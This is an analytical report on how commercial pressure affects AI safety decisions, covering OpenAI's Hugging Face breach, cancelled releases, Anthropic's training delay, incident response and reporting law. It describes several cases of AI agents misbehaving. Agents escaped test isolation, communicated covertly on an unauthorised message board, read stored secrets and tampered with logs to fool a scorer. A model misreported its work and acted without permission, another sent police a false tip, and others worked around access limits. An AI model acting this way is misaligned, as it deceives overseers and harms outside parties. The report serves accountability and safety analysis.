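For many products, the argument is right. In the rollout above, about ten customers receive a false confirmation in the first month. If each loses $300 and the company repays them, finding the error this way costs $3,000. Having reviewers check 30,000 simulated trials, at six minutes each and $60 an hour, would cost $180,000, and the simulation might not include the situation that causes the error. Waiting for that much evidence would also keep a useful assistant from the company's other customers.

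David Robinson oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches of OpenAI's most advanced models and helped to draft its Preparedness Framework. In October 2026 he resigned and published an essay in The Atlantic, *I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken*. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his main argument. Robinson accepted that OpenAI had "thrived by trial and error", but wrote that this approach "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures grow as systems become more capable.

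He compared the companies that build the most advanced AI with nuclear power stations and busy airports, which need several layers of protection so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster (The News International, 2026, *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*). He wrote that in three and a half years at OpenAI he had never, to his knowledge, met a colleague with practical experience of keeping aircraft flying safely or reactors from melting down. According to 华尔街见闻, he recommended that AI companies borrow much more from industries that already manage such dangers, and that they develop a science that can ensure models make safe choices when nobody is watching before they build significantly stronger systems.

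Robinson also blamed the pace of work, writing that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" without enough care. This is one insider's judgement, and OpenAI had cancelled a launch over safety five days before his essay appeared. An OpenAI spokesperson told Reuters that the company pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down (*OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*, 2026).

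The disagreement is mostly about the worst harm a single failure can do. A wrong hotel cancellation harms one customer, so releasing the assistant to 1% of customers limits the harm to about 1% of what a full release would cause. But if the assistant has access to the whole customer database and can be tricked into publishing everyone's passport details, one attacker in the first 1% could harm every customer. Neither a staged rollout nor a rollback protects against such a failure, so the company has to prevent it in advance, in this case by not giving the assistant access to the database.

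Who takes the risk also matters. Customers in the first stage can agree to try an unfinished assistant, and the company can pay them if it goes wrong, but hotels and other outsiders haven't agreed to take part. Hugging Face was an outsider in this sense, and the breach happened during a test, before OpenAI had released anything for customers to try.

### The release that OpenAI cancelled

OpenAI planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but on 28 September it confirmed that it would not release the model. Astra was better than the company's earlier models at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. However, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Jain told the Wall Street Journal that the model was worse than its predecessor in two ways: it was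 not always honest about what it had or hadn't done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that could be unsafe (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*).

OpenAI's decision to delay its latest model is strong evidence that a leading company will not always launch a product once it has a release date. OpenAI found faults in its own tests shortly before the planned release, and held the model back despite its clear attractions. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) explains that the company had to weigh the model's greater persistence against its unauthorised behaviour, though that persistence was also part of the problem.

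But paying customers would also have noticed and disliked these faults, since a business doesn't want an agent that lies about whether it has finished a job. Market forces do most to prevent this kind of harm, so the decision is weaker evidence of how OpenAI would treat a profitable model that endangered only outsiders. The company was also under unusual scrutiny after a summer of reports about AI agents acting without permission, and it made its announcement the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. None of this makes the decision insincere, but it would have been a harder test of the company in a year with less scrutiny.

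The cost was probably moderate as well, since OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Zeff calls the cancellation rare for a major developer.

OpenAI had already paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), OpenAI attributes the slowdown to the Hugging Face breach and to early signs that Astra might reach the Critical threshold. It later said that slowing down had hurt it competitively, and argued that a company that holds back alone can lose ground to its rivals (*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, 2026).

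### Anthropic's changed commitments and delayed training run

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued against stopping in essays later that year. In November he wrote that halting AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the technology has great benefits and he believed companies could build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever ceased to believe that companies could do so safely.

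There is a serious argument for dropping a promise to pause unilaterally. If a careful company stops while its rivals continue, it loses its lead and its influence over them, and the danger may hardly change. A promise that depends on what rivals do avoids this problem. The argument for keeping the unilateral promise is that a promise matters most when it is expensive to keep. A company that decides case by case can nearly always find a reason not to stop yet, and outsiders can't hold it to anything. Amodei himself wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that a "race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives" could make the risks worse.

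On 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had voluntarily postponed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model. Anthropic moved the start from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to protect the model's weights better against theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what people intend. No incident had prompted the decision. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff to alignment and other safety work.

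The company had also paused general releases of new frontier models. As an experiment, it adopted a 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using that model for research on making later models more capable (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026) explains in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that Anthropic's other research would continue during the delay, but adds that the group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect.

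The two judgements measure different things, since a customer might get the next model six weeks later even if the research behind it lost only a few days. The estimate also doesn't measure the improvements in security and alignment that Anthropic said it wanted the time for. If 100 people used those six weeks to make the weights much harder to steal, the delay would be worthwhile even if it postponed no capability.

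The same forecasters expected the waiting period to have a larger effect if Anthropic kept to it while AI took over more and more of AI research. A 14-day wait would then delay the full automation of that research by a median of about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. The delays are limited because researchers can keep using the best model already in service, which is only slightly behind. Both sets of estimates come from the same forecasting model, so their broad agreement is not independent confirmation.

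Outsiders can't easily tell how much Anthropic gave up by pausing pretraining. In the LessWrong comments on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), one person asked whether the company had just finished a round of pretraining and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that a false public claim would be very risky because an employee might expose it. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026), a writer who follows the industry closely, partly accepts Amodei's claim that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz says the company has sometimes made sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes hasn't, and in other cases may have had little choice.

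Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). One day's price for a newly listed company is poor evidence of what investors think about safety, but it weakens the assumption that a public company can't afford to announce a delay.

Amodei said that Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. The travel company's rule about criteria also applies here. If Anthropic published its criteria for the security and alignment work before it knew the results, outsiders could check whether the work had met them when training started, or whether Anthropic had gone ahead just because it was January.

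## Responding to warnings and incidents

Even after a careful launch, the travel company will discover faults its tests missed. The first sign may be small and ambiguous, such as a hotel manager's email about an odd cancellation. The company should decide in advance who acts on such a warning, because people busy with a release will find it easiest to wait. OpenAI's staff had several warnings before the company's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

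### A procedure for the travel assistant

One engineer on each shift receives every alert by phone, and a colleague gets it if the first doesn't answer within ten minutes. Reports from people should go to the same engineer, because a call-centre worker who has heard the same complaint three times may notice a problem before software does. The engineer records each report and its time, so anyone who sees a second odd cancellation can find the first.

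As with a rollback, the engineer may suspend the cancellation feature, or the whole assistant, without asking anyone. But restarting should require written approval from the person who signs off launches, after they have read what went wrong and what has changed since. Where possible, the engineer should suspend only the faulty feature. If the assistant can still answer questions and give customers a phone number for cancellations, a pause costs the company much less, and people will be more willing to order one.

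Engineers can investigate most alerts before deciding what to do, but stopping should be the default for a short written list of serious ones. The list might include cancelling the booking of a customer who wasn't in the conversation, or using a permission that nobody granted. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a rule of this kind that the company adopted after the breach. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under such a rule, engineers need evidence that it's safe to continue, whereas they would otherwise usually need evidence of danger to justify stopping.

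The engineer copies the logs and suspends their scheduled deletion before anyone repairs the system, because repairs can destroy evidence. When OpenAI took a compromised internal system offline on 5 July, it preserved the system's storage before putting a rebuilt version into service. OpenAI's technical report, published in August, has a timeline of the agents' activity going back to April.

The engineer tells a senior manager within an hour. Affected customers and hotels should hear the same day, even if nobody can explain the fault yet, because a customer who learns today that a room is gone can still book another. The first message should say what the company knows, what it doesn't know and when it will write again.

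Finally, the team turns the incident into a test that every later version must pass. If the assistant cancelled the wrong booking because two hotels had similar names, testers should add 50 more pairs of similar names, since a test with only the original pair would be too easy to pass. They should also replay the incident's logs through the monitoring software to see whether it raises an alert. OpenAI built a test from its own incident and found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's usual system prompt and surrounding software.

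### Why people hesitate to stop

Suppose an alert has a 2% chance of being real, and ignoring a real one would do $5 million of harm (both figures are invented, as are those below). The expected harm from carrying on is $100,000. Early in a project, a pause might cost $20,000 in idle computers and staff time, so the engineer should stop. In the last week, the same pause would also make the company miss its launch date, which would cost another $500,000. A manager who compares the two costs will now carry on, although the danger hasn't changed. Pausing in the last week is justified only if the alert has at least a 10.4% chance of being real, compared with 0.4% earlier. If the company bears only half of the harm, both thresholds double.

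An engineer who sees an alert before a launch also has a personal incentive to carry on, because colleagues will know who delayed the launch but won't ask about the alert if nothing goes wrong.

One remedy is to schedule time for pauses. If the last round of testing produced ten serious alerts and each took four hours to resolve, the next plan should include 40 hours for them. A pause then uses time that the team has already set aside. If there are no alerts, the team finishes early.

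Reviewers also need a reason to take later alerts as seriously as the first. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how software flagged faulty training tasks, including some that rewarded a model for cheating. Human reviewers dismissed some of the flags as false positives, so those tasks stayed in training longer than they should have. Anthropic is tightening its criteria for dismissing a flag. The travel company could have a second person recheck a random sample of dismissed alerts each week.

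The same post reports that Anthropic did stop some of its work. By spring 2026, it was producing training tasks faster than it could check them, so in April it froze all changes to them for about a month. It found problems in more than 10% of the tasks in use. It also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new product features. Public criticism of the summer's incidents can't explain these decisions, which came earlier. The decisions also didn't prevent Anthropic's own incidents. The company acknowledges that this work overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside firms.

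### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped the isolated computers meant to contain them during an internal test of their hacking skills and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The table lists what people did, according to OpenAI's technical report.

| Date | What people saw and did |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, and cases of agents reaching the internet without permission |
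| 27 June | A security alert led staff to an evaluation whose agents were using the message board; on-call staff advised that stopping the run was not required |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff found that agents had taken control of an internal system, and took it offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced a breach, and OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
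| 19 July | A new alert arrived at 12:03 UTC, and staff began stopping the runs at 17:37 |
| 20 July | OpenAI found evidence that its agents were involved and informed Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed its role publicly |

Rejecting the advice of 27 June and stopping that run might not have prevented the breach. The break-in came two weeks later, in other runs, through a flaw that OpenAI didn't yet know about. A pause would have helped only if staff had used it to work out what the agents were doing and how to contain them.

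The decision to resume on 7 July matters at least as much. By then OpenAI had fixed the weaknesses it had found, but the leaders responsible for the response did not know about the message board or understand the significance of the agents' communication, although some of their colleagues had seen it in May. Under the travel company's procedure, approving a restart would have required an explanation of what the agents had been doing, and a shared record of warnings would have made the May sighting easier to find.

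On 19 July, staff took five and a half hours to begin stopping the runs. During that time, at about 14:43, the agents read 956 stored secrets from OpenAI's own systems. Under the new 30-minute rule, staff would have paused the runs by about 12:33 if they had classed the alert as severe and hadn't mistaken it for a false alarm.

OpenAI published both of its accounts on 26 August. It wrote in the technical report that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In the accompanying post, it wrote that they "should have", which is closer to admitting a mistake.

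OpenAI also says that its current monitoring software, which reads the models' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but the software was not running on these evaluations. The estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitoring during the investigation, when it already knew what to look for. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and no one acted on the one on 27 June.

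OpenAI went public quickly, within a day of making the connection. This is only a weak sign of openness, because Hugging Face had already announced the breach and its investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server in their evidence.

### What employees had warned about

The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reports a commercial motive missing from OpenAI's accounts. Months before the breach, two employees emailed top executives their concerns that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that testing needed to move as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. According to Business Standard's reprint of the article (2026), reporters saw the messages, and the employees said OpenAI added no security protocols in response to the warnings.

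The two accounts differ on who knew and why the company didn't act. OpenAI describes a communication failure in which one team saw something that the leaders handling the July incident didn't grasp. The Times describes executives who received a direct warning and put the schedule first. Both could be true, since the emails were about monitoring in general and OpenAI's reports discuss particular sightings. But better communication between teams would not fix the problem the Times describes.

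No public evidence proves that the release dates caused the breach. The on-call staff who advised against stopping on 27 June may never have heard of the emails. The model that did most of the damage was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so it had no launch date. The most plausible link is through monitoring. The employees asked for more monitoring during testing, and OpenAI now thinks monitoring would have given an earlier warning. To establish the link, an investigator would need to know whether the employees' concerns covered these evaluations, and whether OpenAI would have extended its monitoring to these evaluations if the schedule had been looser.

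The published investigations can't settle this. OpenAI asked the outside reviewers, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only 7 to 13 July, which leaves out both the May sighting and the June alert (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* that the company's own report contains essentially none of its employees' reasoning. OpenAI says it is still reviewing how its staff responded.

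A similar failure happened at an organisation with no product to launch. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise and deliberately left it connected to the internet. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute no longer gives models internet access as standard in these tests. The incident suggests that testers underestimated these models even without a commercial incentive, though a public body can have deadlines too.

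People inside a company also have to feel able to raise a warning. In early October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, two of whom had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. OpenAI says it fired the researchers for mishandling sensitive information and has repeatedly denied punishing them for speaking out about safety, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Outsiders can't yet tell which account is right. Even if OpenAI's is, the company would still have to persuade its remaining staff that it won't punish them for reporting a problem.

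### Anthropic and the false police tip

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about a real unsolved murder. Anthropic had told the model to make up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the instructions ruled out purchases, new accounts and "destructive" submissions, but not submitting forms in general. The model wrote that it had seen someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description.

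Anthropic found the tip in its own logs on 28 September, 72 days later, and published its report 11 days after that, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). The police had flagged the tip as spam and never passed it to investigators, but they called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Most of that delay came before Anthropic knew about the tip. In its August post, the company said it had generally checked evaluations by reviewing a sample of transcripts afterwards, a method that can easily miss a single false tip.

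The tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Models also exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token, and evaded limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. The company describes the real-world impact as minimal and the behaviour as much less severe than the hacking incidents it had disclosed earlier.

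Anthropic's searches for those hacking incidents show how hard it is to know when an investigation is complete. The company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases. It then found a fourth, from January, in a set of transcripts it had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a later search of about 481 million transcripts. Software picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the search found no further cases of similar or worse severity. A company that announces its first count as final may have to correct it in public, so publishing the scope of the search with the count is safer.

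After finding the website incidents, Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would reliably catch such behaviour. This is a good condition for restarting because it depends on evidence rather than a date. The suspension also makes models harder to test on the work customers will give them, because they can't reach real websites. Anthropic's account gives no evidence that commercial pressure caused the false tip. A simpler explanation is that whoever wrote the instructions didn't think about tip forms.

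### Telling regulators the whole story

Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, lost far more because of how it described a crash than it did from the fines that followed. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Cruise staff played a video of the crash to officials the next day, but connection problems may have kept some officials from seeing the dragging. Staff who knew about it did not point it out.

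Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that investigated for Cruise and General Motors, reported in January 2024 that Cruise's leaders had been preoccupied with correcting news reports that blamed their car for the first collision. It did not conclude that they intended to deceive regulators. A company trying to protect its reputation can therefore give a misleading account even if everything in it is true.

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash. In 2024, the federal road safety agency fined Cruise $1.5 million for incomplete crash reports, and Cruise agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine after admitting that it had filed a false report. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December, citing cost and competition.

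Waymo's problems in November 2026 were less serious and did not end its service. On 11 November, California barred its driverless cars from freeways after several had driven into a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. The ban applied only in California, but Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides throughout the country, Fortune reported that month. It continued to operate on city streets, and said that nobody was hurt.

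By the end of November, Waymo had also issued two safety recalls, one for a fault it could not yet fix, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026). Announcing a fault before there is a fix is uncomfortable for a company, but it lets riders and regulators decide what risk to accept in the meantime. We can't conclude from the comparison with Cruise that openness saved Waymo's permits, because no Waymo car had dragged a pedestrian, as a Cruise car had.

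### Reporting deadlines in law

The table sets out the main AI incident-reporting rules in the EU, California and New York. The deadlines in its first row come from a voluntary code of practice that accompanies the EU's AI Act. The Act itself requires these reports "without undue delay".

| Rule | Who must report | What they must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | Serious incidents, such as deaths, serious harm to health or property, and disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for serious cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for other serious harm |
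| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Serious incidents, including breaches of fundamental rights | 15 days at most; 10 for deaths, 2 for critical infrastructure or widespread infringements |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Catastrophic harm; death or injury from loss of control or from tampering with or theft of a model's weights; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
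| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Large developers of similar models | Incidents similar to California's | 72 hours |

The EU presumes that a general-purpose model falls under Article 55 if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Article 73 applies to high-risk systems, so the postponement of the high-risk rules probably delays its practical effect too.

It is unclear whether these rules would have covered the Hugging Face breach. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that the Article 55 duties apply once a model is on the market, which the main model never was. However, GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, also ran commands on a Hugging Face server, so the company might have had to report that part.

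California's law can cover an unreleased model, but because nobody was physically injured, only its provision on deception could apply. That provision requires the model to deceive its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. It excludes deception that occurs in an evaluation designed to elicit it. METR and Redwood told Forlini that the agents had tried to tamper with logs of their own actions to fool the test's automated scorer. Lawyers could argue about whether this meets the definition.

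Most of these deadlines start when a company learns of an incident or determines that one has happened. This gives a slight advantage to companies that ignore alerts, because their deadlines start later than those of companies that investigate every one. A regulator can reduce that advantage by asking for the date of the first warning as well as the date of discovery. In OpenAI's case, those dates were nearly two months apart.

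A wrongly cancelled hotel booking would fall below all these thresholds. But if the travel assistant revealed European customers' passport details, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation would normally require the company to tell the data protection authority within 72 hours of learning of the breach. The engineer on duty should have that authority's contact details beside the instructions for stopping the assistant.

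## Finding out whether commercial pressure caused a failure

A regulator who knows when a company received its first warning still has to find out why nobody acted on it, because the remedy depends on the reason. Suppose the travel assistant cancels the wrong bookings soon after launch. If managers cut the testing to meet the trade fair date, letting someone else set the launch date could prevent a repeat. If the engineers misunderstood how hotels number their bookings, they needed better advice, and a later date might have changed nothing.

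Commercial pressure caused a failure if more time or different rewards would have prevented it, with everything else unchanged. Lawyers call this a "but-for" test. Investigators can't rerun the launch, so they have to infer the answer from records, witnesses and comparisons. They should consider time and rewards separately, because a team that gets three extra weeks but still earns its bonus from growth may spend those weeks on new features.

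### Explanations that compete with pressure

The same wrong cancellations could have at least four explanations.

| Explanation | What investigators might find | What might have prevented the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial pressure | An engineer asked for a week to test cancellations, and a manager refused because of the trade fair | A later date, or a manager with no bonus for meeting it |
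| Ignorance | Nobody on the team knew that some hotels reuse booking numbers | Advice from someone who had worked with hotels |
| Technical difficulty | The team tested thoroughly, but no available method revealed the fault | Better methods, or launching without cancellations |
| Ordinary error | An engineer copied the wrong address into a settings file | A check by a second person |

These explanations overlap. A team may not know something because its manager cancelled the interviews with hotels to save two weeks, and tired people make more ordinary errors. Investigators therefore need to ask why the team didn't know, or why nobody checked the file. They can also wrongly blame commercial pressure. A manager who refused a test just before a launch might have refused it in a quiet month too, because they thought it was useless.

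Records can rule out ignorance of a danger without showing that commercial pressure caused the failure, as in Uber's crash in Tempe. Uber trained its operators to expect jaywalkers, so the company knew about the danger. Its engineers may still have overlooked jaywalkers when they designed the software, for reasons that weren't commercial.

### A test in five steps

1. Did the company know about the risk? Investigators look for a warning from before the failure and check how specific it was and who received it. "AI agents make mistakes" is too general to count for much. "The assistant confused two hotels with the same name" is specific enough to act on.

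2. Did anyone propose a safeguard, such as a test, a limit, a delay or more staff? If nobody did, pressure is a less likely cause, but staff may have kept quiet because managers had rejected similar proposals before.

3. Did someone with authority refuse or postpone it? A safeguard scheduled for after the launch can't prevent a failure in the first week. Investigators should also check that the safeguard would have worked, for example by running the proposed test on the version that failed.

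4. Did anyone record a commercial reason for refusing?

5. Did comparable teams under less pressure do better?

The fourth step is easy to get wrong because nearly every launch has a deadline. If investigators would find anxious emails about the deadline in 90% of failed launches and 80% of successful ones, such emails are very weak evidence that deadline pressure caused a failure. An email in which a manager refuses a particular test because of the deadline is much better evidence, since few successful launches should have one. Investigators rarely know how few, because they seldom search the files of products that worked.

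The last step is the hardest, and even a clear result may not show whether pressure caused a particular failure. Suppose 8% of rushed launches lead to a serious failure, compared with 5% of otherwise similar launches without the rush. Pressure has then raised the failure rate by 60%. But if pressure never prevents a failure, five of every eight failures among the rushed launches would have happened anyway, so without other evidence, the chance that pressure caused any given failure in that group is only 37.5%. That chance would exceed 50% only if pressure more than doubled the failure rate. The comparison therefore helps investigators judge how much pressure matters in general, but they need the earlier steps to judge a single case.

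### Applying the test to the GPT-4o update

The sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 is a good test case because both OpenAI and its employees have described the decision to release it.

OpenAI knew about the risk in general, and wrote that it had discussed the risks of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while". Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that in March, Sam Altman and other leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Those emails concerned earlier versions, and a busy executive could have taken them for praise. The testers' doubts about HH, the version OpenAI released in April, were a more specific warning.

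The evidence that anyone proposed a safeguard is weaker, and other outlets make the claim stronger when they retell it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a tone team that discussed its doubts about HH. The Decoder writes that the team "warned against the release", and Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* describes it as "overruled". Telling colleagues that a model feels wrong is not quite the same as asking managers to hold it back, so the answer at the third step is yes only if the team's doubts amounted to a request for delay.

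The reason on record, that users in the A/B test liked HH, doesn't settle whether the motive was commercial. OpenAI's reliance on return rates makes a commercial motive plausible, but people also return to a product that helps them. The "Code Orange" memo set a growth target, but it came six months later, so it isn't evidence of what managers thought in April. OpenAI said afterwards that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", which is consistent with either a wish for growth or an honest belief that a thumbs-up means a good answer.

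There is no clean comparison for the fifth step. Anthropic had been able to test for sycophancy since 2022, but it also sells a chatbot, so it could have started earlier because it knew more about the problem, not because it faced less pressure. OpenAI is a more useful comparison because it greatly reduced sycophancy in GPT-5 while still competing for users, which shows that commercial pressure did not make the fault unavoidable. Technical difficulty also contributed, because each change in HH had looked beneficial when engineers tested it separately.

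More time alone would probably not have prevented the release, because two more weeks of the same A/B test would have produced the same favourable results. Different rewards might well have prevented it, since managers who gave less weight to return rates would have had more reason to listen to the testers. Willison similarly thinks the biggest mistake was letting the automated evaluations and A/B tests outweigh the testers' judgment. But the version OpenAI would have kept instead of HH was also sycophantic. The reward for bringing users back therefore probably contributed to the release of HH, but it explains much less of ChatGPT's sycophancy as a whole.

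### What people in the industry report

Most research on how companies handle such decisions relies on asking the people who work there. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of practitioners whose work touches on fairness, privacy, transparency, safety and similar concerns. Of these studies, 106 used interviews, 28 used surveys and 26 used workshops. Only two ran controlled experiments.

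More than 120 of the studies mention that companies often give this work a lower priority than other AI development. Practitioners described understaffed teams and deadlines set by the people building the product, which left time only for superficial checks. Several studies found that leaders resisted the work when it would cost money or delay a launch. Start-ups had more trouble than large companies, because they were struggling to survive and had no dedicated teams.

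The same review strongly supports a rival explanation. More than 120 studies also found that practitioners lacked the expertise to do the work well, even when it was their job. Some applied every fairness measure in a toolkit without understanding what the measures meant. Since the review covers 161 studies, at least 80 must report both problems. An interviewer who hears that a team had too little time and training can't tell which would have been enough to prevent a failure.

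Commercial rewards also helped in some cases. Work on explaining models' decisions gained support when customers asked for it, and practitioners won over their managers by pointing to reputation or coming regulation. Some companies began assessing employees partly on how well they document their work, which directly addresses the neglect of unmeasured work that Holmstrom and Milgrom describe. Deng and colleagues report that fairness testing and documentation became more routine from about 2023, although most of that evidence compares different groups of people. Vaast's study provides stronger evidence on this point because Vaast interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023.

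Interviews can reveal proposals that were never written down and explain why staff stopped making them. They are less reliable about causes. Someone whose safety project failed has a reason to blame the budget, and the manager who refused to fund it may remember the proposal as weak. The interviewees are mostly engineers, user researchers and responsible-AI specialists, so the manager's account is often missing. The number of studies also doesn't show what share of companies is affected, because different research teams may have interviewed people at the same few firms.

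Deng and colleagues warn that most of the studies they reviewed concern older kinds of machine learning, and that researchers have paid little attention to frontier developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Only nine of the studies included participants from Asia. Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft Research, so they know the industry well, but their employer has an interest in the subject.

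### What companies publish

Public documents let researchers compare companies without relying on anyone's memory. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for 45 facts about each of 30 widely used agents, as of 31 December 2025. Eight of the facts concerned safety, and the researchers found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety entries.

Only four of the 30 agents had safety evaluations of the agent itself: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. For others, developers relied on tests of the underlying model, which don't cover what happens once the model has tools and permissions. Developers published capability benchmark scores for nine of the 30 agents. There were no internal safety results for 25 of them.

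Ten agents gave users a detailed trace of their actions, and six gave a summary of their reasoning. Twelve either had no usage monitoring or only told users when they had reached their usage limit. For many business products, the researchers couldn't tell whether a customer could monitor individual runs. Twenty agents had a documented way to pause or stop them, but four autonomous ones did not. On some business platforms, the only option was to stop every agent at once.

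Developers may have safety practices that they haven't disclosed. HubSpot, for example, reported that an outside firm had tried to break into its system but didn't publish the method or results. Staufer and colleagues wrote "None found" where they could find nothing and kept "None" for confirmed absence. They didn't test the agents, and they received substantive comments from the developers of only four of them. Two-thirds of the safety entries for business agents were empty, compared with 44% for chat assistants. Suppliers may show documents to corporate clients under a confidentiality agreement, which could explain the gap even if those clients demand more evidence.

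The gap between published capability scores and published safety results could arise because companies publish what helps them sell. It could also arise because small companies leave safety testing to the model's developer, or because their lawyers advise against publishing. The index doesn't show which of these reasons apply. If later editions recorded the same facts, researchers could see whether disclosure changed after a new law or a large client's demand.

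### What incident catalogues count

The Agent Incident Registry, which includes the Replit deletion, contains 487 records of publicly disclosed events involving AI agents. In 336 of them, a generative AI system took the action itself, and 81 of those (24%) involved actual harm. Kumar and colleagues stress that the 24% is not a failure rate, because they don't know how many times people used such agents in total, including when nothing went wrong.

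The 24% share of records involving harm depends heavily on who publishes what. Of the 336 records, 242 came from security researchers' disclosures and demonstrations, and only three of those involved harm. The other 94 were attacks or failures in real use, and 78 of them did harm. If researchers had published twice as many disclosures and demonstrations, with the same proportion involving harm, the share would have dropped to about 15% without any product becoming safer. Leaving out the ten websites that supplied the most records raises the share to 40%.

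The registry is even less suited to finding commercial causes. It has categories for how an agent failed, how independently it was acting and what protections it had, but none for deadlines, staffing or sales targets. In 390 of the 487 cases, it's unclear from the sources how the protections performed, and a manager's reasons for leaving out a protection are harder to discover. The researchers' employer sells security products for agents, a conflict of interest they disclose.

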